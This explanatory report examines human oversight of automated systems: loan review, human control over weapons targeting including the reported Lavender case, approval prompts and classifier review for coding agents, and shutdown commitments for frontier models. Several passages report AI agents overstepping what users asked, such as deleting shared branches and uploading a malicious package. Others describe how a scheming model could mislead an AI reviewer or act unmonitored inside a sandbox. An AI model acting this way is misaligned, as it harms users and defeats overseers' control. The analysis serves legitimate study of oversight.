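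The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also recommends a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. It objects that large AI developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify risks. The government had two months to respond but made no commitments by the deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

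Financial regulators have also expressed doubts about relying on a human in the loop. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important. A lender, for example, could make a senior manager answer for the results of its scoring software instead of relying on a loan officer to catch mistakes one at a time. Unlike the loan officer, the manager can commission tests, see results for thousands of applicants and withdraw the software. This protects the bank and the financial system better than it protects an applicant, who wants to know why the bank refused her and whether it will reconsider.

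### A right to object

The best defence of a duty to provide human review is that it requires somebody to listen to the applicant, give reasons and answer for the outcome, even if reviewers catch few errors. If the software has the wrong income for her, she may be the only person who knows. A reviewer who would never have noticed the error can correct it once she sends in her payslips.

Review on request can also be more thorough. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people and has 50 hours of staff time for review. Reviewing every refusal would allow three minutes for each. If the bank reviewed only contested refusals, and 100 applicants contested theirs, it could spend half an hour on each, and the reviewer could read the applicant's objections. But most people may not object. If refused borrowers contested decisions as rarely as American insurance customers do, only about two of the 1,000 would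 ask for a review, and not necessarily the two with the strongest cases.

An appeal is also of little use if the bank sends it back to the same officer, who has the same red mark on her screen and the same targets. Laux suggests designing institutions on the assumption that overseers are fallible and may have bad incentives, using principles such as required justification, collective decisions, transparency and the possibility of challenge in court. Doing this for every small loan would be expensive, but doing it only for the minority of refusals that applicants contest would cost much less.

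Applicants must know that there is something to contest before they can contest it. Crick observes that people may not realise that AI materially influenced a decision about them, and that a general description of the system may not help them understand their own case. In the UK, the new right to this information applies only to solely automated decisions, so it does not cover a refusal by an officer who considered the case seriously but was influenced by the software. The need for appeal and accountability is therefore a good argument for letting people contest any significant decision that software influenced, even if an officer has already looked at the file.

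## Human judgment over the use of force: AI in targeting and weapons

A human check on AI in war has to work before anyone fires, because nobody can undo an air strike, whereas a refused borrower may be able to appeal. Campaigners against autonomous weapons want governments to guarantee "meaningful human control". The US military promises "appropriate levels of human judgment", which commits it to less.

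### From a slogan to a theory

The campaign group Article 36 was using the phrase "meaningful human control" by 2013, as governments began to debate weapons that could select and attack targets by themselves. The principle was that humans should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Supporters thought "control" was stronger than "judgment" and less ambiguous than terms like "human in the loop". Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and about 1,000 researchers signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control, and Denmark declared that all use of force must remain under it.

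The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before anyone had worked out what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply a theory, starting from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of ordinary moral responsibility. On that account, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to strong reasons for acting differently, and if that process was their own. Someone whose agoraphobia stops them from helping a stranger in the street fails the first condition, because they see the reason to help but can't act on it. Someone acting under brainwashing fails the second.

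Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which commanders act, and turn the two tests into necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander would not attack a building with children inside. A weapon tracks that reason only if it would detect children who were there, not report children who weren't, and hold its fire accordingly. A weapon can have a good record without tracking the reason. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without error, but only because the wolves in its pictures usually stood in snow, so it would have mislabeled a husky in snow.

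The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may justly hold her to account for its effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do, nobody meets the condition.

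Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack, which some critics of autonomous weapons consider essential. Roorda, who defends such weapons, argues that NATO's existing targeting procedures would provide enough control, because commanders who followed them would use the weapons only where they behaved as intended. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control from a distance and in advance, but they doubt that commanders could do everything the procedures demand. Before sending out an autonomous drone, a general would have to consider its accuracy, whether it could obey the laws of war in that place, whether her staff could deactivate it at once, and whether the enemy could hijack it, and she might be unable to do so even though the procedures require it.

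The theory leaves open whose reasons count as relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway. In their view, she is guilty because the weapon is under her meaningful control. That seems right as an account of blame, but it also means that a government could truthfully claim meaningful human control over an unlawful attack. Most people who hear the phrase probably take it as a promise that such attacks won't happen.

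### What the Pentagon's wording permits

The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of the directive when President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise those levels of judgment. The phrase dates from the first version in 2012. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that it had not changed and was a centrepiece of the US position in talks at the United Nations.

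The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. That phrase never appears in Pentagon policy (CSIS, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*). The directive also does not ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, according to the definition quoted by DefenseScoop (2023). A homing missile that locks on after launch can qualify as semi-autonomous.

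The main safeguard for autonomous weapons is a review by senior officials. Three of them must approve a weapon before formal development and three again before the military fields it. Several kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or vehicles by shooting at objects rather than people, when an attack comes too fast or in too great a number;
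- supervised weapons that protect deployed drones in a similar way;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The second exemption shows why the Pentagon wants a flexible standard. If a dozen missiles were approaching a ship, a sailor who had to approve each interception might have time to approve only the first few. An appropriate level of judgment here could mean deciding when to switch the system on and watching for malfunctions.

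The directive also has requirements that inspectors could check. Weapons must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or break it off or ask for more input. Their controls must show operators clearly what the system is doing and how to deactivate it. But the policy section does not specify how much judgment is appropriate for which weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing the chance to clarify this. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic adds that officials can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need and that the directive does not bind the CIA.

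The directive also applies only to weapons, a limit that matters more for present-day AI. Software that recommends whom to kill but leaves the killing to a pilot would probably fall outside the directive. The Pentagon's general AI principles would still require its staff to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but the software would not need the senior review.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

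Israel's reported use of AI targeting software in Gaza is the best-known test of a claim that humans control targeting. *‘Lavender’* (April 2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, described a system that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The investigation drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting.

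According to these officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants and looked for similar people in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as possible targets. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked several hundred of the people it had marked and found that 90% were linked to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

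The sources said that the one identity check that remained for suspected junior militants was for an officer to confirm that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice. The armed groups had no women in their ranks. A senior officer identified as B. said, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target", and described himself as having "zero added value as a human".

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It also said its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians.

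Both accounts could be partly true, since the reply states what the directives require and the officers described what they did. A military can require analysts to verify every target and still have units that ignore the rule under pressure. B. said that commanders shouted for more targets and that the army lowered the score needed for a strike on days when it had too few. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

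The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to accept. +972 Magazine obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military data science centre described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said the military had used it in 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. He also made his own claim of human control, assuring his audience that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions". The lecture is good evidence, independent of the anonymous officers, that such a tool existed, but it can't show how anyone used the tool after October 2023.

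### What a check like this could catch

If the officers are right, the check would have caught almost none of the errors that mattered. It could detect a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but the sources said the system also wrongly marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who had a militant's name or old phone. Most of those people were presumably men.

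If 10% of 37,000 people were wrongly marked, that would be 3,700 people, though the real number could be higher or lower. A sample of 300 would measure the accuracy to within about three percentage points either way, but only for the score threshold in use at the time. When the army lowered the threshold, it included people who looked less like known militants, so the share of mistakes probably rose. Judging who counts as linked to Hamas is also difficult, and one source said the training data included civil defence workers.

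Checking 37,000 people would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at half an hour each. An intelligence officer told Middle East Eye, according to The Conversation, that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". Yet B. said he did dozens of these checks a day, and 60 would have taken only 20 minutes, so he could have looked at each person for longer unless other duties filled the rest of his shift. Another source defended the short check as deliberate, saying that an officer's time was worth spending on senior commanders but not on junior militants.

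Software was also only one cause of the deaths. According to the sources, commanders chose to bomb suspected militants at home, where their families were, and permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF denies that it makes such assessments categorically. If the sources are correct, those families would still have been in danger even if Lavender had made no errors or an officer had spent an hour on each name.

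Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the military opens its systems to inspection. RUSI also thinks the evidence suggests that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. But the six officers may not be typical, and nobody outside the military knows how many of the people Lavender marked were targeted in strikes.

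### Who was in control

Under the military's account, Lavender's use could meet both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions. An analyst who examined the intelligence herself could notice that a phone had changed hands, so the whole process would respond to the relevant fact. If she knew the database's weaknesses and accepted that she was answerable for the result, responsibility would trace to her.

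If the relevant reason is the legal duty to spare civilians, then on the officers' account Lavender failed to track it. A man with his brother's old phone would have received much the same score as his brother, just as a husky in snow would have passed for a wolf, and nobody looked for the mistake. But the commanders reportedly knew about the 10% error rate and accepted it for speed. One source said, "Mistakes were treated statistically". If the relevant reasons are the commanders' own, Lavender tracked them well.

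Tracing gives a clearer answer, assigning at least as much responsibility to the people who approved the lists as to B., the officer who listened for a man's voice. B. knew that the system made mistakes but had little information about any particular target. The people who approved the lists had seen the results of the sample and could have demanded a better check. This is a strength of the theory, because an inquiry that looked only for the human in the loop would find B. and might make him the "moral crumple zone" for a policy he didn't choose.

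The problem would be harder to see under the American wording. An officer selected each target, and the army reportedly preferred unguided bombs for junior militants. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover unguided munitions or software that isn't a weapon, so the US military could use the same arrangement without having to meet any of the directive's requirements.

An earlier case shows what a person can contribute under better conditions. In 1983, Soviet warning systems reported an American nuclear attack to Stanislav Petrov, an officer of the air defence forces. Petrov knew the technology's limits, judged that it had malfunctioned and did not raise the alarm. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) emphasises that he had 30 minutes to decide and the power to override the machine, and argues that policymakers now use "on the loop" to move people further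 away from systems that act in milliseconds. Petrov had 90 times as long to consider one alarm as B. reportedly spent on a target. Even so, one success doesn't prove that officers are reliable, and he might have guessed wrong.

Critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI may select targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

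### When a supplier wants its own limits

Companies that sell AI to the military can try to set a stricter standard by contract. In February 2026, the Pentagon was in a dispute over fully autonomous weapons with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement about what an autonomous weapon is.

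The effect of such a limit would depend on how "fully autonomous weapons" are defined. Suppose a contract forbids the use of a model in fully autonomous weapons, and the military uses the model to produce a list of targets that an officer approves in 20 seconds each. Under the Pentagon's definitions, no autonomous weapon is involved, because an operator has selected every target. The company could truthfully tell the public that it had kept its AI out of fully autonomous weapons.

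President Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security makes it riskier for suppliers to insist on limits, because it requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their technology. Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations note that observers largely see this as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), agencies had 90 days to carry out the order, and waivers can last at most a year.

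The government has a reasonable argument for this. Voters can remove a president but not a supplier, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work when she gives the order. But if no supplier may hold out for a stricter standard, the military alone decides what counts as appropriate judgment. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the memorandum requires AI systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable" and preserves accountability through the chain of command. A steerable system does what its operators direct, but that helps only if they have the time and information to direct it well.

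### Promises between governments

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks recorded that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

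The two descriptions are not equivalent. By his own account, B. was involved in every decision he approved, but he probably would not have said he controlled them. Without a text, neither government can show that the other has broken its commitment, and neither public can tell which version its leaders accepted.

Later that month in Geneva, governments at a UN arms conference agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the conference did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Dozens of other countries have wanted a treaty that requires meaningful human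 control.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn. Two months later, an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by October 2027, about a year before the Geneva experts are due to finish their text.

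### Is vague wording worth having?

Diplomats have good reasons to accept a vague phrase. Rivals that would never agree on a minimum review time can agree that humans should keep control, and the shared phrase gives them a starting point for negotiation. A precise rule written now might also fit future weapons badly. Even a detailed theory cannot remove all the vagueness, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect the required level of responsiveness to vary with the setting.

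A government can also make a vague phrase more precise later, and the US Senate may soon do so. In June 2026, its Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define the phrase. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. The military would also have to record the data and logic behind each target selection and keep a central repository of failures and near misses. The bill would forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

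But this draft came 14 years after the phrase first appeared, and the Pentagon had kept the wording when it revised the directive in 2023. In the meantime, the vague wording led outsiders to believe that the policy guaranteed a human in the loop, while some Pentagon leaders saw it as a bureaucratic barrier to building autonomous weapons at all, as Lawfare describes. Precise wording would have served both campaigners and weapons developers better.

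The greater danger is that every side can claim to comply with a vague promise of human control. The IDF can cite its directives, the Pentagon its design requirements and China its statement after Shenzhen, without having to show what an operator did before a particular strike. Such a promise is a reasonable starting point for negotiations, but it gives the public little reason for trust.

Negotiators could make some progress without settling what "meaningful" means by requiring each military to record who approved a target, what information that person saw and how long the decision took. Governments would keep most of these records secret, and an inspector might still disagree with a commander about whether five minutes was enough. But a military that kept such records could no longer rely on its written procedures alone when someone alleged that its officers had spent 20 seconds on each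 target. The record-keeping rule in the Senate's draft includes part of this. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to judge whether weapons work as intended, but this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

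## Approving the actions of AI coding agents

Outsiders can only guess how carefully military officers check the targets that software gives them. Programmers usually have less at stake when they approve an AI coding agent's actions, but software records those approvals, and Anthropic has published figures on them.

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file editor and a terminal for running commands. When a user asks it to fix a bug, the model reads the relevant files and proposes a command. Other software runs the command, and the model uses the result to choose its next step. This repeats until the model finishes or gets stuck. A bad command can delete files or publish a password immediately, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does no harm until someone follows it.

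### Asking permission

Many coding agents pause and ask the user before they act. In Manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code can read files freely but needs approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user can approve an action once, allow it from then on, or refuse. The agent waits for her answer, so she is in the loop in the strict sense.

Developers have described these permission prompts as an important protection. GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents calls them "a key safety mechanism" and says that all actions by its command-line agent require them. In its security documentation, Anthropic tells users, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains how users of its agent, Codex, can turn the prompts off, but says that "you still control Codex's level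 of autonomy". In that sense, a user who reviews nothing is still in control because she chose the setting.

Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover individual subscribers, the user is also responsible for every action the service takes on her behalf and should not rely on any action without independently confirming its accuracy. As far as the law allows, the terms limit Anthropic's liability to $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater.

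A user may find it hard to meet this responsibility, because an approval prompt shows her a command and she has to work out what it would do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of a project's code. The agent tried to delete branches from a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. To catch this at a prompt, she would have to notice that the command named the copies on the server.

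### What users do with the prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June 2026, nearly half of the active users who ran Claude Code in a terminal had also written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

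A high approval rate doesn't prove that a user is careless, just as it didn't for the loan officer who nearly always agreed with her software. Most commands are harmless, and OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work, which suggests that they read the plans. But users may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.

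Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Developers call this approval fatigue, and it resembles the learned carelessness of people who monitor reliable machines.

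The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with files they would hate to lose. Anthropic also benefits commercially if customers let its agent run longer unsupervised. Still, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and the commands were meant to be obvious. Tired programmers probably would not catch most subtle commands.

### Rubber-stamping or watching?

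Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favourable account of users who stop approving each step. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic infers that users move from approving every action (being "in the loop") to watching and stepping in when necessary (being "on the loop").

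Intervening occasionally instead of approving each of a coding agent's actions could be a sensible change. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that people who deal with many automated processes have neither the time nor the capacity to control each one in detail. If a system needs constant correction, its owner should reconfigure or replace it. A better system needs only occasional intervention, provided that the interface shows people what is happening, suggests what they could do, and lets them act quickly and reverse their intervention.

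But the interruption figures are weak evidence that users are watching for danger. In 32% of interruptions, the user was supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other common reasons were that users had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but Anthropic doesn't list stopping a dangerous action as a common reason. It also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Users who approve each step also have less need to interrupt, because they can reject a step instead.

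Watching an agent also requires the user to stay at the terminal. By January 2026, about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch for that long. Even an attentive user may be too late to interrupt a command that deletes a database in under a second. Users may be right to give up on approval prompts they no longer read, but watching the agent isn't necessarily a better safeguard.

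### One harmful command among 200

Suppose a programmer answers 200 prompts a day, and one of them is for a harmful command that she could not undo. It is equally likely to come at any point in the day. If she does as well as Anthropic's testers, she has a 17% chance of catching it among the first 50 prompts and a 5% chance among the other 150, or 8% overall. Over 100 days, she stops eight harmful commands and approves 92. If each prompt takes her five seconds, she spends about 28 hours answering all the prompts.

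One alternative is to limit what the agent can do. If the agent has no password for the company's live database, it can't delete that database, however tired the programmer is. Suppose such limits make 70 of the 100 harmful commands impossible. She still catches 8% of the remaining 30, so about 28 take effect.

Another option is to ask her only about irreversible steps. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its models took through its interface for developers appeared irreversible, so these prompts could be rare. Suppose she gets five a day, including the harmful one. The table shows how many harmful commands would take effect in 100 days, depending on how well she reads the prompts.

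| Arrangement | Prompts a day | Harmful commands that take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 200 | 92 |
| Ask about everything, with limited permissions | 200 | 28 |
| Ask about irreversible steps, and she catches 17% | 5 | 83 |
| Ask about irreversible steps, and she catches half | 5 | 50 |
| Ask about irreversible steps, with limited permissions, and she catches half | 5 | 15 |

Asking less often saves her a lot of time but improves safety only slightly unless she also reads more carefully. She might, since a rare prompt suggests something unusual is happening, but it is only a guess that she would catch half. Software also has to recognise which steps are irreversible, and she will never see the ones it misses. Limited permissions work without her attention, but they also block legitimate work that needs the missing access.

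### Intending to check

Programmers would probably say that they intend to review what their agents do. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked people about such intentions. Fifty-six participants, mostly computer science students in Milan, each inspected seven answers that they believed an AI had given to questions about short videos. After each answer, they rated their trust in the system and chose how they would use it for a similar task.

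In 59% of the 392 choices, participants said they would use the AI but check its output independently. They rejected its help in 29% and delegated fully in only 12%. Even when they rated their trust as high, they kept some control 79% of the time.

However, checking took these participants no effort, because they were describing a future task that they never had to do. A programmer with a deadline has to stop working to read each command. Participants also became more willing to delegate as the session went on, although their trust didn't show the same trend. The odds of choosing a more hands-off option rose by an estimated 22% with each task, which would roughly triple them between the first task and the seventh. The estimate is uncertain, and Chiatti and colleagues cannot tell whether participants were tired or had become comfortable with the AI.

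Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, studied CoSLR, a tool that uses several AI agents to help researchers review scientific literature. CoSLR cannot continue until the researcher approves the search strategy and selects the papers, and she must approve the final report before exporting it. After about 15 minutes with the tool, 35% of the 63 participants reported high trust in its summaries without additional human checking. Participants who expected it to save them more time tended to trust unchecked summaries more.

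The average rating was 3.02 out of 5, so participants were lukewarm overall about unchecked summaries. Islam and colleagues also measured what people said, not how carefully they used the checkpoints. But someone who is willing to trust an unchecked summary has little reason to read it closely because the software requires a click.

### Software that reviews instead of the user

Developers now rely less on the user's attention. OpenAI's Codex runs commands in a sandbox that by default blocks network access and lets the agent change files only in its workspace. The agent needs approval to go beyond these limits. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced an option that sends approval requests to a second AI agent instead of the user.

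*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI to illustrate how automatic review reduces interruptions. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without review. A second agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions.

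Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, sends risky actions to a second model called a classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. Claude Code's prompts do explain complex commands to human users in plain language, so users lack this protection. The medical students discussed earlier followed wrong advice more often when a model explained it fluently.

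In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so having both review every command would have raised that share to just under 90%. Auto mode also rarely blocks safe commands. In an earlier evaluation, it stopped 0.4% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, and the agent could usually find another way to proceed.

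But 89% may be too optimistic for everyday mistakes. In that earlier evaluation, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In the missed cases, the classifier usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic admits that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully.

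Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The sandbox and the reviewer can also fail. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer, and that a scheming model could disguise a request or do harm inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not monitor.

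### Have the claims changed?

Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual subscribers and small teams in August 2026, and later extended this to all plans. It now states in its documentation that the classifier "reviews actions instead of you", and warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety. Organisations that use its settings for American health privacy law still start in Manual mode, so unless they switch, they get the kind of review that did much worse in Anthropic's own experiment.

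Other statements are less consistent with the new arrangement. In August, the security page that described the classifier still included advice to review commands before approving them, although auto mode shows users few commands to approve. The consumer terms in force since October 2025 make users responsible for all the agent's actions, including those that only the classifier reviewed. Users who read these terms could easily conclude that they are still supposed to be the main safeguard.

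Auto mode may also weaken another check, the agent's own pauses to ask questions. In February, Anthropic called these pauses an important kind of oversight, after finding that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking. This suits a user who wants to leave the agent alone, but it gives her fewer chances to learn what the agent is doing.

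Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells autonomous agents, so it has a commercial interest in this position, but its experiment supports the argument. It would prefer regulators to focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. That is a better goal but harder to verify, because a user can have a stop button and never look at the screen. Regulators could ask developers to repeat the experiment with programmers working on their own projects, and to publish how many dangerous commands users stop when they are watching an agent without approving each action.

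## Promises that an advanced AI model can be shut down

People who worry about the most advanced AI models often hear that somebody could always turn the model off. This could mean stopping one agent, closing a service, withdrawing a model from every customer, or recalling copies that other people have downloaded. A programmer can stop a coding agent with a keystroke if she is watching it, but even a company that can stop its own agent in seconds may have no way to disable a downloaded copy.

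### Who can turn off what

Whoever runs an agent can halt it, usually within seconds, but this doesn't undo what the agent has already done. In one of the incidents described below, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and stopping the agent would not have removed the package.

Most leading models run on servers that belong to the developer or a cloud company, and customers use them over the internet. The company that runs the servers can shut the service down, probably within minutes or hours. This may harm customers who depend on it, and the same model may still be available elsewhere, such as through a cloud company's own service.

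To withdraw a model from all customers, the developer has to cut off access in every service that offers it. A government may be able to order this. The developer would still have the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, so it could restore the model later or keep using it internally.

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy. The developer can take down the download page, but nobody can recall every copy. Nobody can recall every copy after a theft of the weights either.

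| Power | Who holds it | How fast it works | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a running agent | Whoever runs it | Seconds, once someone decides to | Anything the agent has sent or changed |
| Close a hosted service | The company running the servers | Probably minutes to hours | The same model in other services |
| Withdraw a model from all customers | The developer, or a government that can compel it | Hours, in June 2026 | The weights, and use inside the company |
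| Recall downloaded weights | Nobody | Never complete | Every copy that its owner keeps |

These speeds don't include the time people take to notice a problem and decide what to do. Suppose an agent takes one action every ten seconds. A stop command that works in one second instead of a minute prevents about six actions. If staff take six days to notice that something is wrong, the agent will already have taken almost 52,000.

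### What policymakers have asked for

In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, made voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached that level. "In the extreme", the companies would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk low enough.

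This is mainly a promise not to start deploying a model that is too dangerous. It arguably also implies that a company would withdraw a model that proved too dangerous after release, since leaving it in service would mean continuing to deploy it. But the text doesn't mention shutdown, and each company chooses its own risk thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate".

California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a covered model. According to the law firm Pillsbury, developers would also have had to state in writing the conditions under which they would carry out a shutdown.

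"Full shutdown" meant that the developer would stop training and operating the model, along with any modified versions under the developer's control. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. This exclusion made the requirement possible to meet, but it also let a developer comply while thousands of copies ran elsewhere.

The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. This might have helped if the developer was reluctant to stop or had not noticed a problem. But the operators could not have used it to shut down a finished model running on someone else's computers.

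SB 1047 required developers to test whether a model was dangerous, which is different from testing whether they could shut it down. A shutdown test could reveal, for example, that the company had forgotten a cloud partner or that the only engineer with the right password was unavailable. The committee's amendments would have required outside audits from 2028, and a good auditor might have asked the developer to demonstrate a shutdown.

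The White House Accord of September 2026, which President Trump signed with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, requires less than SB 1047 did. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". Companies must monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, and ensure the models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways". An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently, and a board committee receives the reports.

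The Accord requires companies to fix the problems they find, which could mean shutting a model down, but its layers cover monitoring and auditing rather than the ability to stop a model. It is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

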